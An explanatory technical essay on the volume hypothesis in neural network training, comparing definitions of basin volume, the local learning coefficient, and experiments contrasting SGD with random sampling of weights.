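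Like an attraction basin, such a basin can include weights with very high loss. But the same minimum can have more than one basin under this definition. In the one-dimensional landscape, the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 0.5 to 1.5 both qualify. Safran and Shamir divide weight space into suitable convex regions, then ask how likely random starting weights are to fall in a region with a low minimum. The definition suits that question, but we can't use it to say how large a given minimum is.

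### Straight lines from an anchor

Many volume estimates for neural networks use a method from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They define the basin as the points in a neighbourhood of the minimizer whose loss is below 0.1, and explain that they chose this set because its volume is efficient to compute. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and move away from the minimizer until the loss reaches the cutoff. Call the distance r(u).
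2. Repeat this for 3,000 directions.
3. Average r(u)^d, where d is the number of weights, and multiply by ω_d, the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

They use the result to explain why a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimizer. That basin is a different region from the one in their result, and none of the three steps involves an optimizer. In their conclusion, they ask how to identify the attraction basins of good minima correctly.

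Scherlis and Belrose point out that the definition is also incomplete, because Huang and colleagues don't say what counts as a neighbourhood. They work out which region the formula measures. Suppose a region contains the whole straight segment from a central point, the anchor, to each of its other points. In direction u it then contains every distance from 0 to r(u), and nothing beyond. Integrating over distances and directions gives

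volume = ∫ (∫₀^r(u) s^(d−1) ds) du = (1/d) ∫ r(u)^d du = ω_d × average of r(u)^d.

Huang and colleagues use this formula, which gives the volume of the largest star-shaped low-loss region around the anchor. If a straight line from the anchor leaves the low-loss set and re-enters it farther out, the volume doesn't include the second stretch.

Scherlis and Belrose call the size of this region the local volume of the anchor. They mostly reserve "basin" for the entire region that flows towards low loss, though a footnote mentions "KL basins" and an appendix mentions an "ellipsoidal basin". Fan and colleagues, who use the same method, use the term star-convex basin volume and note that it always underestimates the true volume.

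### A curved valley

A two-dimensional valley shows how much the straight lines can miss. Its floor runs straight for 10 units and then bends into a half circle of radius 5. The loss at any point is the squared distance to the floor, and the threshold is c = 0.01. The low-loss set is a single connected corridor 0.2 wide, with an area of 5.17.

Straight lines from an anchor in the middle of the straight stretch reach all of that stretch and the beginning of the bend. Straight lines from an anchor in the middle of the bend soon run into the inner side of the corridor.

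| Anchor | Area of star-shaped region | Share of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the straight stretch | 2.2 | 43% |
| Middle of the bend | 0.78 | 15% |

The two anchors lie on the floor of the same valley. Both have zero loss and the same curvature, 2 across the valley and 0 along it, but the local volume at the first is almost three times that at the second. A reader who treated local volume as the size of a minimum would conclude that there are two minima and that one is larger.

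The gap grows quickly with the number of weights. If there are 500 pairs of weights, each with a valley of this shape, and the overall loss is the largest of the 500 pair losses, the low-loss set is still one connected piece. When the anchor is in the middle of a bend in every pair's valley, the star-shaped region around it is about 10^411 times smaller than the whole piece. That region is also more than 10^220 times smaller than the one around an anchor in the middle of a straight stretch in every pair's valley.

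Two anchors can have different local volumes even if they compute the same function. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first layer's weights by α > 0 and the second layer's by 1/α leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps the star-shaped region around the old weights onto the region around the new ones. Dinh and colleagues calculate that it multiplies volumes by α^(n₁−n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, n₁ − n₂ is 77,400, so α = 1.01 multiplies any finite local volume by about 10^334.

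If both layers have the same number of weights, the volume stays the same. Fan and colleagues use an example like this to suggest that local volume is more robust to rescaling than other flatness measures. In their measurements, they also scale each random direction by the norms of the network's filters, a standard correction for such symmetries. Scherlis and Belrose instead weight the volume by the initialization distribution. Each correction changes what the volume measures, so two volumes are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

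### Similar behaviour instead of low loss

In their experiments, Scherlis and Belrose also replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of two networks, one with anchor weights θ and one with other weights θ′, averaged over a set of inputs. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. In most experiments they set the limit at 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two networks within this limit assign to any answer differ by at most about 7 percentage points on average.

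A KL neighbourhood can be defined without correct labels, and its anchor doesn't have to be a minimum. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore measure networks partway through training. They expect KL neighbourhoods to be more compact than low-loss regions and closer to star-shaped.

On training data, the KL neighbourhood and the low-loss neighbourhood are the same if the anchor assigns probability 1 to every correct label. The divergence on each training input is then −log of the probability that θ′ assigns to the correct label, which is the cross-entropy loss of θ′. The two neighbourhoods differ if the anchor is uncertain, as language models usually are, or if the inputs are not the training inputs.

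Scherlis and Belrose mostly use held-out inputs to define the KL neighbourhood. Networks in the same low-loss piece can agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere, as in the three-unit network of Kim and colleagues. A KL neighbourhood computed on inputs where they disagree separates these networks. It therefore measures the volume around one anchor in which networks behave like that anchor. The volume hypothesis concerns the low-loss set, so these measurements test it only indirectly. Scherlis and Belrose defend using the KL neighbourhood instead by noting that the Hessian of the KL divergence is closely related to the Hessian of the loss, but that relation holds only near the anchor.

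Their best-known estimate is that a random draw from the initialization distribution would produce the trained language model Pythia 31M with a probability of about 1 in 10^(360 million). Here, producing the model means landing in the star-shaped KL neighbourhood of this one set of weights, so networks elsewhere in weight space that behave the same way don't count. Including copies that differ only in the order of their units would barely change the exponent of 360 million, since a layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 orderings. The estimate also leaves out parts of the same connected region that a straight line from these weights can't reach without leaving the region, and nobody knows how much volume those parts hold.

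### How fast the volume shrinks

All of these volumes depend on a threshold. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, avoid choosing one by measuring how the volume changes as the threshold goes to zero. They take a ball around a minimum w* in which no point has lower loss, and let V(c) be the volume of the points in it whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than c. For small c,

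V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ,

sometimes with an extra power of log(1/c). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

In the one-dimensional landscape, the left piece has length 2c^(1/4) and the right piece 8c^(1/2), so the coefficients λ are 1/4 and 1/2. Halving the threshold c shortens the left piece by a factor of 1.19 and the right one by 1.41. The left piece is therefore the larger one once the threshold is small enough, but how small also depends on the constants 2 and 8, which λ leaves out.

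If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. Each flat direction along a smooth sheet of minimizers lowers λ by 1/2, so the curved valley has λ = 1/2 at both anchors instead of 1. The valley's bend doesn't affect λ. Lau and colleagues prove that λ also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including the layer rescaling that changed the local volume by a factor of 10^334.

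The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In that theory, when several solutions fit equally well, the Bayesian posterior weight of each falls roughly as n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples. In the one-dimensional landscape, the integral that Smith and Le use gives more weight to the right minimum up to about 234 examples and to the left one after that.

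To estimate λ for a real network, Lau and colleagues run noisy gradient descent from the trained weights, with an added term that pulls the weights back towards their starting point. They measure how far the average loss rises above its starting value and multiply the rise by n/log n. Each stiff direction adds 1/2 to the estimate, by the same calculation that gave T/2 per stiff direction in the valley model. Liu and colleagues inferred 5 million stiff directions for GPT-2 small, which would give a λ of about 2.5 million, compared with 62 million if no direction were flat.

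The choice of ball can also affect λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball can never raise λ, because the λ of a region is the smallest λ at any point in it. For example, a ball around x = 6 that is large enough to include x = 1 has λ = 1/4.

Scherlis and Belrose measured V(c) itself, partly to compare unrelated networks at realistic thresholds. When they varied the limit c on the KL divergence for Pythia, the volume changed roughly as c^(d/2), as if no direction were flat. Studies of the local learning coefficient find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence or the weighting by the initialization distribution explains the difference.

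Measuring along straight lines could also explain the slope of d/2. A random direction is almost never entirely flat, so in a quadratic valley the distance to the boundary is proportional to √c. Its d-th power is then proportional to c^(d/2), however many flat directions there are. A slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that the region has no flat directions.

### Minima that are not isolated

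A common objection from singular learning theory is that neural networks hardly ever have isolated minima, so picturing minima as separate bowls is misleading. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a whole curve or surface of parameters can compute the same optimal function. The volume at low loss thresholds then depends mainly on how many directions are flat and how flat they are, and much less on the curvature of the other directions.

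The objection also applies to comparisons of λ, because different values of λ don't imply different minima. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on two crossing lines. Near a typical point of the line w₁ = 0, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the line, so λ is 1/2. Near a typical point of the line w₂ = 0, it grows as the fourth power, so λ is 1/4. The lines meet at the origin, so they belong to one connected low-loss set at every threshold.

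Something similar may happen in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe this as a move from a memorizing basin with a higher λ to a generalizing basin with a lower one. They study networks with one hidden layer of K squaring units, d inputs and p outputs. For typical solutions of networks that aren't too wide, they derive

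λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

Each unit has d + p weights, and one direction per unit is flat because rescaling its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

If the training loss stays near zero throughout the move, the run traces a low-loss path between the two "basins", so they are parts of one connected low-loss set. The memorizing region is also not a basin of attraction for that optimizer, because the run passes through it and ends elsewhere. According to Cullen and colleagues, the coefficient indicates which region Bayesian inference favors, while the optimizer determines when training moves from one to the other. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

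### Which comparisons hold

A local volume is the probability that a random draw of weights lands in the region that straight low-loss lines reach from one anchor, or the ordinary volume of that region. It is therefore a lower bound on the probability or volume of the whole piece that contains the anchor. But lower bounds on two pieces don't bound the ratio of their sizes. If network A has a larger local volume than network B, the piece that contains B may still be larger, or both networks may be in the same piece.

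The last possibility is realistic. Draxler and colleagues joined ResNet-20 networks by paths on which the training loss reached 0.032 on average, well below the cutoff of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues use. At that cutoff, networks joined this way lie in the same low-loss piece, even though each would get its own "basin volume". Huang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with poisoned ones, which were also trained to misclassify held-out examples. They found poisoned solutions close to every point they checked along a normal training run, but measured larger volumes around the ordinary solutions. Calling the ordinary solutions larger minima would also require showing that no low-loss path connects the two kinds.

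Fan and colleagues argue that a local measure may be more useful than the volume of the whole piece, because that volume may be infinite and the piece contains networks with very different test losses. This is a good reason to measure local volumes, as long as we read them as properties of places in weight space. In the valley model with equally strong noise in every direction, the amount of room around a place affects how long training stays there.

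None of these methods measures an attraction basin. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the volume of a region and how densely training fills it as separate factors in the probability of an outcome. As future work, they propose placing the anchor at the starting weights instead and measuring the region of starting weights that lead to the same final behaviour. This would come close to measuring an attraction basin, but measuring along straight lines may work badly. If final behaviour is as sensitive to the starting weights as the destinations that Ly and Gong recorded for VGG-12, a straight line from the anchor would leave the region almost immediately, and the estimate would miss nearly all of the basin.

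## Comparisons of training outcomes with random sampling

Low-loss volume determines how often guess-and-check sampling finds a solution, and the volume of attraction basins determines how often training finds it. We can therefore test whether the two volumes agree, without locating the edge of any region, by training many networks, sampling many others at random, and comparing the results.

### Volume and density

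Scherlis and Belrose write the comparison as an equation. Let μ₀ be the initialization distribution, and let A and B be two regions of low training loss that don't overlap. The mean density of A is

D(A) = P(training ends in A) / μ₀(A),

which is how many times more often training ends in A than a random draw lands there. Before training starts, every region has a density of 1. It follows that

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)].

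The log odds of ending in A rather than B equal a log volume ratio plus a log density ratio. This holds for every optimizer by the definition of D. Whether volume explains an outcome depends on how large the two terms are.

In the one-dimensional landscape from the beginning, with c = 0.0001 and evenly spread starts, the left low-loss piece is 2.5 times as long as the right one, but training ends on the left a quarter as often as on the right. The density ratio is therefore 0.25/2.5 = 1/10. The two definitions of size give the same ratio only when the density ratio is 1.

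For a case closer to practice, let A contain the low-loss networks with a test accuracy of at least 90%, and let B contain all other low-loss networks. Suppose that training ends in A 80% of the time, so the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.4. Very different volumes are compatible with this result, as these invented numbers show:

| Volume of A relative to B | Density of A relative to B | Sum of the logarithms |
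|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 + 0 = 1.4 |
| 1/1,000 | 4,000 | −6.9 + 8.3 = 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1/250 | 6.9 − 5.5 = 1.4 |

If training ends in set A four times as often as in set B, it could be favouring either set's weights, depending on the sets' sizes. If A is a thousand times smaller than B, training has to favour A's weights by a factor of 4,000. If A is a thousand times larger, training favours B's weights by a factor of 250. We can't tell which is true from training runs alone, so we also have to sample weights at random to compare the sizes of A and B.

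A and B don't have to be separate minima. The solutions of Kim and colleagues' three-unit network form a connected set, and we could put those with outputs above 0.7 at x = 0 in A and the rest in B. The equation would still hold even if low-loss paths connected every trained network to every other.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

The strong version of the hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of the final weights θ would then be proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density of the initialization distribution and L is the loss, treated as a negative log-likelihood. Any two regions with the same loss would have the same density, however small they are.

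Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and show that it fails for a quadratic loss. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one direction and 4 along another, and the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution. After time t, gradient flow has multiplied their spread by e^(−t) in the first direction and e^(−4t) in the second. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.05) both have a loss of 0.005, but at t = 1 the density at (0.1, 0) is 40 times as high. Equally strong noise in every direction would eventually make the density equal at points of equal loss, but SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions.

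The between-basin version allows such differences inside a basin and requires training to match volume only when we compare whole basins. Applying it means deciding where one basin stops and the next begins, which is difficult if low-loss paths join them. Scherlis and Belrose also offer a weaker version that doesn't use basins: for suitable choices of A and B, which they don't specify, the log volume ratio is larger than the log density ratio even at the end of training.

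The test-error version, from *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), states that among weights with zero training error, the regions with low test error have a large volume. It doesn't mention the training process, so we can test it by sampling alone, but even if it is true, it doesn't explain what training does. Training could favour the small regions, as it does in the one-dimensional landscape. Training could also find solutions that generalize well even if most of the volume belonged to solutions with high test error.

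Scherlis and Belrose measured only the volume term. They trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, both normally and with the poisoning that Huang and colleagues had used. By the end, the star-shaped local volume was smaller around the poisoned network, which generalized badly, than around the normal one. It had been larger for much of training, and the order reversed at around step 30,000. Estimating how often normal training would reach weights like those of the poisoned network would also require the density term.

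### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard and colleagues measured both the volume ratio and the odds, treating each way of labelling a test set as a separate function. Region A then contains all weights that fit the training data and give one particular labelling. The Bayesian posterior probability of a labelling is the probability that random weights give it, given that they fit the training data. The volume ratio is the ratio of two labellings' posterior probabilities, and the odds are the ratio of the frequencies with which SGD finds those labellings.

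To estimate the frequencies, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and 1 million networks for each experiment and counted how often each labelling appeared. They could not estimate the posterior by counting random networks, because random weights almost never fit the training data. They instead used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches that of random networks with infinitely wide layers. They chose fairly wide layers for the networks they trained.

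The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on two-class tasks, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the small group with the highest probabilities, which also had low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler and isn't the main reason networks generalize.

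A million runs can't measure probabilities much below one in a million, and 100 test images have about 10^30 possible labellings. The direct evidence for agreement therefore concerns the most common functions. For squared loss, the comparison also includes only functions that appeared both in training and in samples from the Gaussian process, so it would leave out a function that one method found often and the other never found.

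The agreement was not exact. Switching from SGD to Adam or other optimizers slightly changed the frequencies. Changing the batch size did too, although a different learning rate could offset that effect. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such differences may arise because simple functions occupy more of weight space than complicated ones, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam may partly cancel this advantage by rescaling their steps. The density ratio would then favour complicated functions, which could explain why these optimizers often generalize worse than SGD.

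Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, raise the more basic objection that an approximation that needs infinite width doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that the approximation works well for the functions computed by random networks of finite width. But they also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior of finite networks by sampling and found larger differences from SGD.

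### Guess-and-check with few examples

Guess-and-check avoids the approximation by sampling real networks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew uniformly random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. They also tried pattern search, an optimizer that uses no gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that SGD's own bias toward certain solutions is of secondary importance.

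Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They used SGD to train 2,000 copies of LeNet to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 images, and guess-and-check to sample 2,000 others that classified the same images correctly. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With the usual smaller starting weights, whose scale depends on the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3% but guess-and-check didn't improve.

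The scale of the initial weights matters because large weights produce large outputs. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin z between its two outputs, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is about −e^(−z). At z = 20 the slope has a magnitude of 2 × 10^(−9), so SGD that starts from large weights nearly stops once it has fitted the data. SGD that starts from smaller weights keeps moving after that point and ends with decision boundaries farther from the training images.

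The change of scale doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number doesn't change which class these ReLU networks choose. Any set of networks defined by how they classify inputs therefore has the same probability at either scale. The volume ratio between good and bad classifiers didn't change, so the improvement from 83.6% to 96.3% came entirely from the other factor in the decomposition, the density ratio.

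Networks with zero training error can still differ in loss, so SGD might generalize better only because it fits the training examples by a wider margin. Chiang and colleagues had tried to control for this by dividing each network's output by the product of its layer norms, then comparing networks with similar losses. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest slope of the output with respect to the input, which relates more directly to the distance from the decision boundary. After one pass through the data, SGD had reached about the same normalized losses as guess-and-check, but its networks still generalized better at equal normalized loss, so a wider margin explains only part of SGD's advantage.

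They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks had zero training error, but their loss was still above zero, so SGD could still change the weights. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks were similar to those from ordinary starts.

The choice of normalization also affected conclusions about width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions, because at a fixed normalized loss, random networks that fitted the data became more accurate as width increased. With Peleg and Hein's normalization, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization:

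| Change to the network | Random networks that fit the data | Networks trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| More depth | Lower accuracy | Same or lower accuracy |

Extra width also barely changed the probability of fitting the data by chance, so the benefit of width for SGD must come mainly from the density term. The harm from depth appears in the sampled networks too, so the volume term can account for it. Peleg and Hein don't claim depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks do better when there is more data.

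These results all come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training images. A classifier that guesses each label at random has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of getting all 32 right. With 300 images from ten equally common classes, the chance is 1 in 10^300. Networks don't guess labels independently, but the number of samples guess-and-check needs still grows roughly exponentially with the number of examples.

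### Measuring volume with more data

Some of the methods physicists use to estimate how many arrangements of atoms have a certain energy also work for neural networks. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) treats the weights as particles and the training loss as their energy. It uses a molecular dynamics simulation to move the weights through the loss landscape and estimate the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space, for each combination of training loss and test performance. The simulation keeps each weight within fixed limits because the total volume would otherwise be infinite.

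Across four kinds of task, the networks that filled the most volume at low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. On one task, with 250 training images of handwritten digits, the largest-volume networks had a test accuracy of about 76% at a training loss of about 0.04, compared with 68% for SGD. In an ordinary simulation at a fixed low temperature, test accuracy slowly moved towards 76%, as we would expect if noise carries the weights to regions of larger volume. The advantage over SGD was greater when the networks were narrow.

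These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, and tested this with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Such a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. They trained three convolutional networks, with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, on 30, 300 or 600 images of handwritten digits or clothing, split equally among ten classes.

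They sorted the settings into groups by the number of training images classified correctly and by test accuracy. To estimate the number of settings g in each group, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which starts with g = 1 for every group and a factor f of about 2.7:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Find the group to which the new network belongs.
3. Keep the flips with probability g(old group)/g(new group), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
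4. Multiply g for the current group by f and record one more visit to it.

Whenever the visits are spread almost evenly over the groups, the algorithm resets the record of visits and replaces f with its square root. If the estimates of g were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time in every group, including those with very few networks. The walk can therefore find networks that random draws would practically never find. Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks.

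Among networks that classified every training image correctly, the counts had a sharp peak at one test accuracy. Guess-and-check would almost always land near this peak. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of SGD, using a method that trains ordinary weights but runs the network with only their signs. The table gives SGD's advantage in percentage points:

| Network and data | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
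|---|---|---|---|
| Base, digits | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Deeper, digits | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Wider, digits | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Base, clothing | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Deeper, clothing | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Wider, clothing | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage fell in all six cases as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it fell in three cases and rose slightly in the other three. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as the data increase.

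The trend is weaker if we compare errors instead of accuracy. For the wider network on digits, random sampling made 1.6 times as many test errors as SGD with 30 images and 1.8 times as many with 600. Pakman and colleagues also trained with full-batch gradient descent. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of random sampling's errors to full-batch training's errors rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on clothing. The accuracy gap on digits therefore shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy.

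A smaller gap in accuracy also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in volume. The peaks became sharper with more data, so the number of networks fell off faster on either side. If the logarithm of the count falls as the square of the distance from the peak, a roughly 17-fold increase in the peak's curvature would make SGD's result for the base network on digits as atypical at 600 images as at 30. Pakman and colleagues estimated the counts only over a range of ten percentage points around each peak. Where SGD's advantage exceeds ten points, its accuracy lies outside this range, so we can't calculate the volume ratio between typical networks and those SGD finds.

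The amount of data can't fully explain why the earlier results disagree either. The molecular dynamics study found random networks ahead of SGD by about 8 points with 250 digits, while Pakman and colleagues found SGD ahead by 7 to 15 points with 300. The experiments differ in other ways, including the type of weights and the conditions under which they compare networks. SGD's 68% accuracy in the molecular dynamics study is low, since it reached 77% to 84% in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks with only 50 more images. A better-trained baseline might have removed the sampled networks' advantage.

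The effect of width also remains unclear. Pakman and colleagues found that widening the network raised the typical accuracy of random solutions in five of six cases, while Peleg and Hein had seen almost no change. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### A model in which algorithms find the rare solutions

For one simple model, mathematicians have proved that an efficient algorithm finds solutions that occupy almost none of the volume. The symmetric binary perceptron has n weights X₁, …, Xₙ, each +1 or −1, and m random constraints. Constraint j requires

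|G_j1 X₁ + … + G_jn Xₙ| ≤ κ√n,

where every G_ji is +1 or −1 with equal probability and κ is a fixed positive number. The weights are a solution if they satisfy all m constraints. We can think of the number of violated constraints as the training loss, so the solutions form the low-loss set at threshold zero. The important quantity is the number of constraints per weight, α = m/n.

Discrete weights can't move continuously, so "connected" has to be defined differently. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) call two solutions adjacent if they differ in one weight. A cluster, the discrete counterpart of a low-loss piece, consists of all the solutions we can reach from a given solution by flipping one weight at a time, with every intermediate setting also a solution.

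Almost every solution is a cluster by itself. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe and colleagues in earlier work, proved this for the symmetric model at every α for which solutions exist. The distance to the nearest other solution is typically proportional to n. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) extends the result to the original asymmetric model, in which each sum only has to be at least κ√n. It also shows that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn flips, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on the model.

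The reason is that a typical solution only just satisfies some of its constraints. Gong and Li explain that about √n constraints are so close to their limit that flipping a single weight has a substantial chance of violating each one. With a million weights, there would be on the order of 1,000 such constraints. If a flip violated each of them with probability 10%, it would leave all of them satisfied with probability 0.9^1,000, or about 10^(−46). It is therefore very unlikely that any of the million possible flips would leave every constraint satisfied.

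Abbe and colleagues nevertheless prove that a very large cluster also exists when there are few enough constraints. For every κ > 0 there is an α₀ > 0 such that if 0 < α < α₀, some cluster has diameter n, which means it contains two solutions that differ in every weight. The theorem holds with high probability, meaning a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. For small enough α, an algorithm whose running time grows as n² finds a solution in such a cluster, also with high probability.

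The algorithm sets most of the weights arbitrarily and the rest in blocks. Before each block, it finds the constraints whose sums are farthest from zero. It then gives each weight in the block the sign that would bring most of these sums closer to zero. Each successive block uses fewer constraints.

If A is the set of solutions in clusters of diameter n and B is the set of isolated solutions, the log volume ratio is extremely negative, so guess-and-check would almost always return an isolated solution. But the algorithm almost always ends in A, so the log density ratio must be positive and larger in magnitude. For the asymmetric model, Abbe and colleagues prove the corresponding result with a diameter of at least (1 − ε)n for any chosen ε > 0. They conjectured that this cluster is rare, and Gong and Li's theorem now implies it.

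The condition on α is severe. For κ = 1, solutions exist up to about 1.8 constraints per weight, while the constant α₀ in the algorithm's construction is about 3 × 10^(−9), or one constraint for every 340 million weights. Other algorithms find solutions at much higher densities in experiments, and numerical studies suggest that these solutions also lie in rare, dense regions. Abbe and colleagues prove that even near the limit of 1.8, some clusters have a diameter proportional to n. These clusters contain solutions that would also satisfy a stricter κ, so some of their weights can change without violating the original constraints.

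The result disproves the general principle that an efficient search must find typical solutions. It doesn't show that SGD generalizes by finding rare ones, because the constraints in this model are random, so there is no pattern to learn and no solution generalizes better than another.

### From small models to large networks

The sampling experiments test the volume hypothesis more directly than measurements of local volume do, because they can compare good and bad solutions even when both belong to a single connected set. But their results may not apply to large networks. Some experiments use binary weights, which allow isolated solutions, whereas a low-loss network with continuous weights has other low-loss networks around it. Others use infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior can be calculated accurately, but finite networks may behave differently. Guess-and-check uses ordinary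 networks, but only with a few dozen examples.

More computing power won't easily close this gap. For the wider network with 600 digits, each of Pakman and colleagues' walkers took 969 million steps, and the run lasted almost four weeks. Gradient descent with equally strong noise in every direction would in principle sample the posterior of a much larger network, but according to Scherlis and Belrose, it would take unrealistically long to reach the correct distribution. A run that stops early could stay near its starting point and merely reproduce the bias of the optimizer that found that point.

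### Volume or simplicity

Even if random networks that fit the data generalize well, volume may be a poor explanation. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is either tautological or ill-defined when researchers use it as a basic explanation. Saying that networks found by guess-and-check generalize because most of the volume generalizes only restates the result. And whether a region generalizes depends on the test data. If we keep the training images but change the kind of images in the test set, a region can go from generalizing well to generalizing poorly without any change in its weights, training loss or volume.

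One argument derives the volume hypothesis from simplicity bias. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and work by Pérez and colleagues indicates that a random network's probability of computing a function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. This bias depends on the architecture and the distribution of random weights, and we can study it without a test set. If the task is simple, the functions that occupy the most volume in weight space will tend to generalize, so the volume hypothesis follows.

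Pakman and colleagues use work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues to connect this bias to the number of training examples. If a random network computes the correct function with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p draws on average to find it, and often stops earlier at another function that fits the data. It therefore chooses among roughly 1/p candidates. By a standard bound for a finite list of candidates, a test error below 5% with 95% confidence requires about

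N = (ln(1/p) + ln 20)/0.05

examples. For p = 10^(−12) this is about 610, and for p = 10^(−120) about 5,600. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a very large network can generalize from few examples if p is not too small.

This argument answers the objection about vagueness, but p is itself a volume, the share of networks drawn from the initialization distribution that compute the correct function. Simplicity bias explains why some of these volumes are large, but not why training should find functions in proportion to them. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD's accuracy changed by almost 13 points while all these volumes stayed the same.
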